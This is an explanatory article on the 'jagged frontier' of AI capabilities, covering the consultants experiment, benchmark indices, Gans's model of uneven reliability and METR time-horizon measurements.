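# Jagged capability frontiers: why AI improves unevenly across tasks, and how one weak task can hold back or release economic value

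## What a jagged frontier is

Artificial intelligence systems do some tasks far better than others that people find about equally hard. Researchers call the boundary between what a system does well and what it does badly its jagged frontier, because it does not follow human ideas of difficulty. Economists are interested because most paid work combines many tasks, and a system that handles nearly all of them may still fail at one.

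By mid-2026 the leading AI models were close to full marks on a standard test of answering questions about charts in scientific papers. They did much worse at following a rope through a tangle in a photograph and reading off the labels it passes. Few people would call either task hard, and the rope probably looks the easier. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 17 kinds of task that involve counting, tracing or comparing shapes, and none of the six got a single rope right. Across all the tasks the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of the items, while three human participants averaged 96.1%, at about half a minute an item. These results date from July 2026 and predate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the weakness may already have shrunk.

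### Tasks, workflows and the boundary

An AI system's frontier is jagged when the system does one task well but does badly on another that people find no harder. If tasks are sorted by how hard people find them, such a system has no single cut-off below which it does every task well and above which it does every task badly.

Saying that a model does a task well requires a threshold, such as nine right answers in ten, and changing the threshold moves the frontier. The frontier also depends on what counts as the system. Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, solved 3.5% of the picture tasks just by looking. When Zhang and colleagues let it write and run its own image-analysis code, it solved 50.6%, but took about 14 minutes per item.

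A task is a unit of work with its own output that somebody else could pick up and use. For example, a data analyst at a retail company produces a sales report every month. She fetches the figures from a database, removes the errors, runs the comparisons, draws the charts, drafts the text and checks the draft against the numbers. Each of these is a task, and each is also a step in a workflow, the ordered sequence that produces the finished report her employer wants. Her job is wider than any one workflow, since it also includes the quarterly forecast, the budget meeting and answering colleagues' questions about unusual figures.

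With a jagged frontier, an AI system can do some steps of a workflow like this well and others badly. It might write excellent text for the report but miss that the database counts returned goods as sales. A manager who read only the text would have no reason to suspect the figures.

### The consultants experiment

The phrase comes from a 2023 experiment that business-school researchers ran with Boston Consulting Group, a large management consultancy. The experiment involved 758 of the firm's consultants, about 7% of those who do consulting work without managing others. The researchers released a working paper that September, and the journal version is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026).

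The researchers divided the consultants between two kinds of work. Each consultant first did a task unaided, as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to one of three conditions: no AI, access to GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), or the same access plus videos and documents on how to prompt it.

One half of the consultants, 385 people, developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, which included proposing ten ideas, segmenting the market, drafting a press release and writing a memo to inspire the staff. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could produce good answers to such requests from simple prompts. One group worked unaided, a second used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 with prompting materials. The two AI groups completed an average of 12.2% more tasks than the unaided group and worked 25.1% faster. Graders scored the answers on a ten-point scale, giving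 the unaided group an average of 4.4, the GPT-4 group 5.7 and the group with prompting materials 5.9, gains of 30% and 34%. A second panel, with experience in footwear design, found somewhat larger gains.

The other 373 consultants got a business case like those the firm uses in job interviews. They had to tell a fictional company's chief executive which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed how it should be read. When given all the material and the instructions, GPT-4 tended to pick the wrong brand.

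| Brand case | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants who chose the right brand | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The two AI groups combined were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The paper's abstract gives this as 19%, which understates the relative fall. The AI users were also quicker, and graders who did not know the correct answer found their recommendations more persuasive, even when the consultants had chosen the wrong brand. A client reading such a recommendation would have had little sign that it was wrong. The group given prompting materials did worst, but the difference between the two AI groups is statistically borderline, so it is weak evidence for any explanation.

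The study shows that the April 2023 version of GPT-4 helped with some realistic consulting tasks and hurt performance on another. It provides little evidence of how common the harmful cases were. The researchers designed the brand case so that the model would fail, adjusted both sets of tasks in pretests until each fell on its intended side of the frontier, and had only one task outside it. They also didn't measure whether the two kinds of work were equally hard. They aimed for comparable complexity, but no consultant did both kinds, and there is no obvious way to compare a grade for a shoe proposal with a right-or-wrong verdict on a brand. The idea of a jagged frontier is also absent from the preregistration, the plan that researchers file before they collect data. They applied it to the results later.

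Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the study's brand case doesn't show which tasks lie outside the frontier now. The experiment also measured people using AI, not AI alone. A consultant who ignored GPT-4 would presumably have scored about as well as the unaided group. So the fall from 84% depended on both a bad answer from the model and a person willing to accept it, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues blame over-reliance. Most later writers use "jagged frontier" to mean only what the model can and cannot do.

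### How the term spread

The related phrase "jagged intelligence" dates from 25 July 2024, when Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, used it in *Jagged Intelligence*, a post on X. He was describing models that could solve complex mathematics problems but got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. They could identify thousands of kinds of dogs and flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlapped. He added that "it's not always obvious which is which" among the tasks models do well and the ones they fail. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that the first exchange involved Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants study who later argued that one weak task can hold back a whole job. Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

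Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, illustrates the idea in her conference talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. She asks the audience to imagine a dashed line through tasks that seem about equally difficult to humans. The frontier weaves back and forth across this line, so some of the tasks lie well inside the frontier, some on its edge and some outside it. In one of her examples, the best models from a year before the talk scored around 50% on a set of doctoral-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines in a drawing crossed once or twice.

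Toner's main concern is whether the unevenness will last. Many people she talks to expect it to end soon, with systems that can do everything a remote employee does. Toner thinks it may persist while AI keeps improving, partly because some kinds of work are much easier to check than others. She adds that AI could still overtake people at most or all tasks in the long run. Karpathy, in 2024, did not consider the failures fundamental, and his own examples have so far supported him. By April 2026, many of the weaknesses people had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone, according to Metz (2026) in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*. But the rope photographs suggest that new gaps were still turning up as of July 2026.

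Some researchers use the word "jagged" more broadly. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists studies that apply it to larger models doing worse than smaller ones on certain tests, accuracy that falls when a model reasons for longer, and performance that collapses as problems grow more complex. These studies show uneven performance across models, settings or levels of difficulty, but the economic argument depends on uneven performance across tasks.

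### Weak, erratic and narrow systems

A system can be poor without being jagged. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, make the point with a formula. For each task *i*, take the model's score, subtract the average human score and divide by the standard deviation of human scores, which measures how widely people differ. The result, *z*ᵢ, says how many standard deviations above or below the average person the model stands. Morris and her co-authors at Google DeepMind limit it to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one freakish score cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index is then the spread of these values across *N* tasks:

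*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² ]

where *z̄* is their average. A model that is two standard deviations worse than people at everything has a *J* of zero, and so does one that is two standard deviations better at everything. In their worked example Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stands 1.99 above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. Its average is a respectable 0.49 and its *J* is 1.50. For the later Gemini 3 Pro the average rises to 1.38 and *J* falls to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, as Morris and her colleagues would agree, but the arithmetic shows that ability and jaggedness are separate quantities.

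A jagged frontier also differs from random error. A system that gets one answer in five wrong on every kind of task, with the failures scattered by chance, is unreliable but not jagged, and its user can expect the same risk everywhere. In a jagged system, the failures cluster. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes the imperfections as "local" and "opaque", meaning that they occur on particular tasks and the user cannot see which ones.

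The picture tests show this kind of clustering. Each of the 17 tasks had only five items, so a zero on any one task proves little. Pooled over 18 runs, however, the errors were too consistent to be due to chance alone. The models undercounted objects, and by more as the number of objects grew. When tracing a path, they usually lost it within the first step or two. When asked to spot differences between two panels, they mostly answered that there were none.

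By this definition, a pocket calculator has an extremely jagged frontier, since it is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Mollick responds to this comparison by saying that current AI performs a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it for. A general model's limits are also harder to see. A calculator has no key for drafting a press release, but a general model accepts requests for a press release and a brand recommendation through the same text box and returns fluent prose for both.

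François Chollet, who designs tests of machine reasoning, would draw the line less sharply. "AI does not have general intelligence," he told Metz. "What it has is a lot of different skills." On that view, a general model is like a large collection of calculators, each with one narrow skill. Chollet had just released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. Untrained people could solve all of them, but no leading system had mastered any. Later in 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize, which runs the test, writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that frontier AI generally plays within the range of human efficiency once it has worked out a game's mechanics. Working out unfamiliar rules is hard to describe as one more narrow skill, so Chollet's description looks less accurate now than it did in April.

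### The human yardstick

People's abilities are uneven too. A good statistician may write badly, for example. In his 2024 post, Karpathy contrasted AI with humans, writing that human abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. But in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) shared a diagram he liked because it showed human intelligence as "also jagged in its own different way".

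Human abilities vary, but they tend to vary together. The central contrast in *Jagged Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, is that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. She adds that exams written for humans rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. A person who passes the bar exam can probably also do a good deal of legal work that the exam doesn't test, but we can't infer the same about a model that passes.

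Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric". They compare a model with the average of many people, since no individual is equally good at everything, and count it as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match that average. If tasks were ranked by how hard they are for a computer, people would look jagged, because they can trace a rope through a tangle with a little patience but fail at a twelve-digit multiplication. The definition therefore partly measures what humans are built to do well. Following a line by eye feels easy because the visual system does the work without our noticing, so the feeling is a poor guide to how much work the task takes.

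The comparison also depends on which humans set the baseline. In the Gemini example, the mathematics baseline comes from people who enter a demanding competition, while the visual puzzle baseline comes from ordinary adults. If both baselines came from ordinary adults, the model's mathematics score would almost certainly reach the ceiling of 3, and the index for Gemini 2.5 Pro would rise from 1.50 to about 2 with no change in the model. The ranking also excludes tasks that no human can do.

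The human ranking is still a reasonable choice for studying work, because people designed jobs around people. An employer who hires an analyst for her statistical skills assumes, without testing, that she can read the labels on a chart. That assumption is nearly always safe with human applicants, and most hiring, training and supervision relies on it.

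## What an average score hides

AI models that do well on one benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method) usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on more than a dozen benchmarks. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and almost as high, 0.68, between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. If one general ability explains all these scores, jaggedness could be superficial, and a buyer could choose a model by a single score.

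### One number for many tests

Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. No single test can compare models released years apart, because early models score near zero on the hard tests and recent ones get nearly full marks on the easy tests. Ho and colleagues therefore assume that each model has one capability, *C*, and each benchmark one difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. An S-shaped curve links the two to the score:

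score = 1 / [1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))]

where *a* sets how steeply the score rises. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings, and looked for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that came closest to reproducing them. Models that took both an older and a newer benchmark tie the two together, so the method can compare models that have no test in common.

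Epoch AI fixes its arbitrary scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026.

A formula that gives each model a single number for ability reproduces benchmark scores well, accounting for about 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores. Ho and colleagues assume ability is one number because this is simple, though they write that it is "of course not the case." Some of the formula's errors follow a pattern. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

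Another way to look for a common factor is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this sum, called the first component, accounts for about half the variance. The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. It is high for models that are good at operating software but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, a pattern that a colleague recognized as Claude's.

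Other analyses attribute a larger share to the common factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts it at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks and cites an earlier study of 591 models that found about 66%. The usual range for human test-takers is 40–60%. These figures differ partly because the share depends on which models or people are tested. In a sample that runs from weak early models to strong recent ones, all scores rise together, whatever the cause. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. But the later group had only four models, and scores on some benchmarks were near the maximum by then, so the fall is weak evidence that the common factor explains less than it did.

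It is also unclear why there is a common factor. According to Epoch AI, models may have one deep ability that improves everything when it rises, or many separate abilities that rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but only a deep ability would make models better at tasks that no developer has worked on. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

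### Weaknesses that every model shares

A common factor describes how models differ from one another, so it can miss jaggedness, which is how much a single model's performance differs between tasks. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on a science exam and 2%, 3% and 4% on tracing ropes through a tangle. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variation between the models. Yet the best model still gets 96 out of 100 ropes wrong. Principal component analysis begins by subtracting each benchmark's average, which removes any weakness that all the models share. If every model scored zero on the rope test, that test would add no variation for the analysis to explain.

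In the Epoch index, a weakness that models share appears as a difficult benchmark. Rope photographs and research mathematics would both get a high *D* if models failed at both, although most adults can handle the rope photographs. The formula fails when the scale includes people, because it gives the more capable of two test-takers the higher score on every benchmark. People far outscored GPT-5.5 on the picture tasks described earlier, but the model would beat almost anyone on doctoral-level science questions outside their own field, and no pair of capability values can produce both results.

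ARC-AGI-3, the set of game-like puzzles without instructions, was a real case of a shared weakness in spring 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5.5, had just set a record of 161.7 on the Epoch index. The puzzle scores were almost no use for judging which model was better, but they revealed something that untrained people could do and neither model could. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since closed that gap.

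Melanie Mitchell's claim that one skill predicts others in people but not in AI needs some refining. A model's rank among models on one test does predict its rank on others, but not whether it will reach a human standard on them.

Finding weaknesses that AI models share requires comparing them with people. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They adapted tests that psychologists use on people and grouped them into ten faculties worth ten points each.

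| Faculty (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

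The total score more than doubled while the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. The memory tests include recalling the name of someone introduced the day before, or an address mentioned earlier the same day. In *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick read the profile as a map of the jagged frontier. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so GPT-5's zero may not hold for its successors.

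The zero also depends on what counts as the system. A product can save notes and look them up later, and a model can take in a very long prompt containing a project's history. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long prompts are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. An employer has less reason to care how the product retains information, as long as it does, so a test of the complete product would be more useful to them than the model's memory score.

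Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, which let points for speed make up for having no memory. Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this, writing that a kind of amnesia would severely limit a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead changes the average, rescoring the same results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. GPT-5's four working-memory scores, rescaled to percentages, are 100, 0, 25 and 50. Their ordinary average is 43.8 and their geometric mean is 1.9, which would be zero if the calculation didn't replace the 0 with a tiny positive number. The ordinary average suits someone who needs one ability at a time, while the geometric mean suits someone whose work needs all four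 at once.

### Gans's bridge

Each score in a profile is an average over many tasks. A user needs to know the AI's local reliability, meaning how often it is right on the task at hand. For the analyst with the monthly sales report, an AI's accuracy on databases in general matters less than its accuracy on her company's database, which counts returned goods as sales. The economist Joshua Gans built his model of jagged intelligence around this difference between average and local reliability.

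Gans places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at certain points, scattered at random. For a task between two known points, it estimates the answer from the nearest known point on each side. Gans assumes that the true answer wanders unpredictably between them, as in Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of a continuous random path. In a gap of length *L*, at a distance *d* from one end, the expected squared error is then

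*v* = *d*(*L* − *d*) / *L*

The error is zero at the known points and peaks at *L*/4 in the middle of the gap. The average error over the gap is *L*/6, so longer gaps mean larger errors.

He illustrates this with a bridge whose pylons are the known points and whose planks sag between them. Spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, so the average span is 5 metres. But in every ten metres, someone crossing the bridge walks 2 metres on a short span and 8 metres on a long one, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

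The general rule follows from the same weighting. A randomly placed task falls into a gap with a probability proportional to the gap's length, so the average gap that users experience is the average of *L*² divided by the average of *L*. With a mean gap *m* and a standard deviation *s*, that gives

experienced gap = *m*(1 + *s*²/*m*²)

For the bridge, *m* is 5 and *s* is 3, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. If the spans were equal, the two averages would be the same. When the pylons are placed at random, *s* equals *m*, so the experienced gap is twice the average gap, and the expected error also doubles.

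This can mislead a company that tests a tool before buying it. Suppose the company can tolerate an average gap of up to 6 metres. If it tests one task from each gap, it measures an average of 5 metres and buys the tool. Its staff then face an average gap of 6.8 metres and would be better off without the tool.

Gans treats scaling, the training of larger models on more data, as adding known points. Doubling the pylons in the same pattern shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The average span falls to 2.5 metres and the average the walker experiences falls to 3.4, so errors halve and the tool now meets the company's limit. The ratio between the two averages is still 1.36, and the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans. Gans suggests this is why surprising failures persist while headline scores improve.

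The experienced average depends heavily on where the new pylons go. Adding one in the middle of every 8-metre span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres and lowers the experienced average to 3.6 metres. That is nearly as good as doubling the pylons, with half as many new ones. Adding one to every 2-metre span instead lowers the experienced average only to 6.6 metres. The plain average is 3.3 metres either way, so a developer judged on it has no reason to choose the better option.

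### Seeing the gaps

The model also puts a value on knowing where the tool is weak. A perfect answer is worth 1 and doing the task without AI is worth 0. The payoff from using the AI falls as *v* rises, reaching zero at an error the user can just tolerate. With the tolerance set to match the 6-metre limit, Gans's formulas give these results for the original bridge:

| User | Share of tasks given to the AI | Average payoff per task |
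|---|---|---|
| Refuses the tool | 0% | 0 |
| Uses it for everything | 100% | −0.13 |
| Sees how long each span is and uses only the short ones | 20% | +0.13 |
| Sees the exact position in the span | 43% | +0.24 |

A user who uses the tool for every task gains an average of 0.67 on a fifth of them and loses 0.33 on the rest, which is a net loss. A user who can see the span lengths can keep the gain without the loss. One who can see exact positions can also use the tool at the ends of the long spans, within about 1.2 metres of a pylon. The tool is therefore worth adopting only for users who have some of this information.

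The advantage of seeing the gaps shrinks as the tool improves. On the bridge with twice as many pylons, even the worst error is within the tolerance, so seeing the gaps adds nothing. But when the pylons are randomly spaced, some gaps are always too long, so seeing them still has some value.

No real user knows exactly where the gaps are. Confidence estimates, citations and automatic checks can show roughly where they are, if they track errors. The consultants with the brand case had almost no way to tell, because GPT-4 wrote fluently whether or not it was right. Users can also learn from experience where a tool fails. But Gans points out that people who have learned to avoid certain tasks get no new evidence about them, so they may not notice when a later model does those tasks well.

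### How much rests on the assumptions

Any unevenness in the gaps between points produces the inspection paradox, even if the points are not randomly scattered. A few enormous gaps can make the difference between the two averages arbitrarily large.

The result about scaling is more fragile. Relative unevenness stays constant only because Gans assumes that new points arrive in the same random pattern as the old ones, so the result is not evidence about real models. Developers choose much of their training data, and unevenness falls if they target weak spots but can rise if they add more of what they already have. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores looks more like improvement targeted at one weak area than like denser coverage everywhere. Gans analyses such targeting separately, under the name "regularity". He also notes that real coverage varies from region to region, which would leave persistently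 hard areas even in a very large model.

Real tasks differ in subject, length, format and other ways, so placing them on a single line is a drastic simplification. With more dimensions, each known point has a territory made up of the tasks closer to it than to any other known point. A random task is still more likely to land in a large territory than in a small one, and Gans proves that the overexposure still occurs. But the length of a gap no longer determines the error, so the factor of 1 + *s*²/*m*² need not apply to it. His figures illustrate the mechanism and shouldn't be used to predict error rates.

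The assumption that users' tasks are spread evenly over the space probably matters more than either of these. If four-fifths of the walking happened on the short spans, the experienced average would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres, which is better than the plain average of 5. This could easily happen, because models learn from what people have written, and people write a lot about the things they commonly ask. But no public text describes the peculiarities of the analyst's database, so the paradox is likely to affect specialised work more than everyday questions.

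Epoch AI's post suggests that tests on which the top models do badly may attract the most attention, which would make published averages too pessimistic. So whether a benchmark overstates or understates a model's ability depends on the benchmark and the user. To correct for either error, Gans proposes weighting each category of task by how often it comes up in the user's own work and reporting the worst categories next to the average.

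## How unevenly AI has improved from task to task

Repeated tests can support three claims about uneven progress in AI. AI may be better at some tasks than at others, it may be improving faster at some than at others, and the order of tasks from strongest to weakest may change. The first can be true without the other two. Suppose AI completed 60% of programming projects and 20% of design projects one year, and 80% and 40% the next. It would be better at programming than at design, but it would have gained 20 percentage points on both, and their order would be the same. The order matters most to an employer who plans around AI's weak tasks, because a list of this year's weaknesses is useful next year only if the order holds.

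### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the time skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks from those fields, and averages the times of the people who succeed. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that can take many steps by itself, then attempts each task several times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

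P(success) = 1 / [1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))]

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. On METR's tasks *β* averages about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 77% of half-hour tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. The longest task it could complete 80% of the time would take a person only about 24 minutes.

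The horizon describes how difficult a task is, though people often mistake it for how long an AI can work alone. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's contractors also start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

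From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Growth then seemed to speed up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR published the method in March 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, reached 4 hours 49 minutes, or one doubling every four months. But METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the doubling time over those nine months could be anywhere from two to ten months, even if the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were exact. The interval is wide partly because there are few suitable tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were competing.

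The long-run trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with allowances for error in the human completion times, including those METR had to estimate because no person had completed the task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

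However, each doubling of the time horizon need not represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less progress than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as equal tenfold rises.

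By 2026 the test had become too easy for the models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even an enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

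### The same measure in other fields

All of those tasks involve software or research. In July 2025, METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks to find out whether other work followed the same trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser.

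Computer use was improving at about the same rate as the stronger fields, so it was not catching up. A fiftyfold gap in time horizon is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling, which is consistent with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. If both keep doubling at the same pace, the lag will stay at about two years while the gap in minutes widens. For example, horizons of 100 minutes and 2 minutes become 800 and 16 after three doublings.

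METR found exponential or faster growth in every field where it could estimate a trend, and it described the trends as similar, though the differences between them compound. The horizon on a mathematics contest doubled about every three months, while the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every twenty. Over twenty months, the first would grow about a hundredfold and the second twofold. Among the intellectual fields alone, doubling times ranged from two to six months, so a year's growth could range from fourfold to 64-fold.

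These rates are rough. METR had to estimate human times for many of the benchmarks, and it assumed that *β* was 0.6 where it had only an overall score. It used a different method for driving, which makes the largest contrast, the one with driving, less reliable. The levels are more reliable than the rates, since no plausible error in the human times would remove a fiftyfold gap.

The time-horizon measure also fails for some work. In tests of video understanding, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Accuracy fell so slowly with video length that extending the trend would put the horizon above 1,000 minutes, a figure METR does not take seriously.

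The choice of fields probably makes AI look more even than it is. People build benchmarks for tasks that are cheap to run and score, and often for tasks on which they expect progress soon. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and the benchmarks test almost none of the skills they need. The benchmarks also leave out physical work, apart from driving. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

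### Work that people are paid for

Two tests from 2025 compare AI directly with professionals, and their results differ widely. One of them, OpenAI's GDPval, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each ending in a deliverable such as a document. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks and compared AI and human work without knowing which was which. They rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the tasks. Margondai and colleagues put more weight on the rough tripling of that share between the 2024 and 2025 generations of models than on the share itself, because graders often disagreed with one another.

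The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent succeeds only if judges find its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, whereas the best AI of 2025 matched professionals on nearly half of another set of paid work. Either result alone would be a poor guide to what AI could do for an employer.

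In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a sixteenfold rise from 2.5% thirteen months earlier. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. The sixteenfold rise does not show that AI improved faster on freelance projects than on GDPval, where scores tripled, because the possible increase depends on the starting score. A score that starts near 50% can at most double. Ratios exaggerate progress on tests where scores begin near zero, and percentage points understate it where scores are already close to 100%.

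Companies have also begun to measure AI on their own work. OpenAI published estimates for its researchers' tasks in *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs without human help, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Both figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which also gives the change over seven months:

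| Estimated human effort | Completed without help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, then, OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on the company's own research, when METR's software tasks could no longer measure the best models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates a much larger gap. He estimates that, at 80% success, forecasts based on METR's chart are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google. He extrapolated his METR figures from models' scores on Epoch AI's index, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

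METR's own cautions still give reason to expect a large gap. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result. OpenAI's estimates are also presumably for staff who already know the code and would need less time than METR's contractors for the same job. A two-hour task at OpenAI may therefore be harder than a two-hour task at METR.

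In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### Proofs and research proposals

AI has improved especially fast at mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard with 28 points out of 42. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the computation took days. A year later, Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard with 35 points, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

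Within another year, AI was producing results on open research problems. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog how, in November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s.

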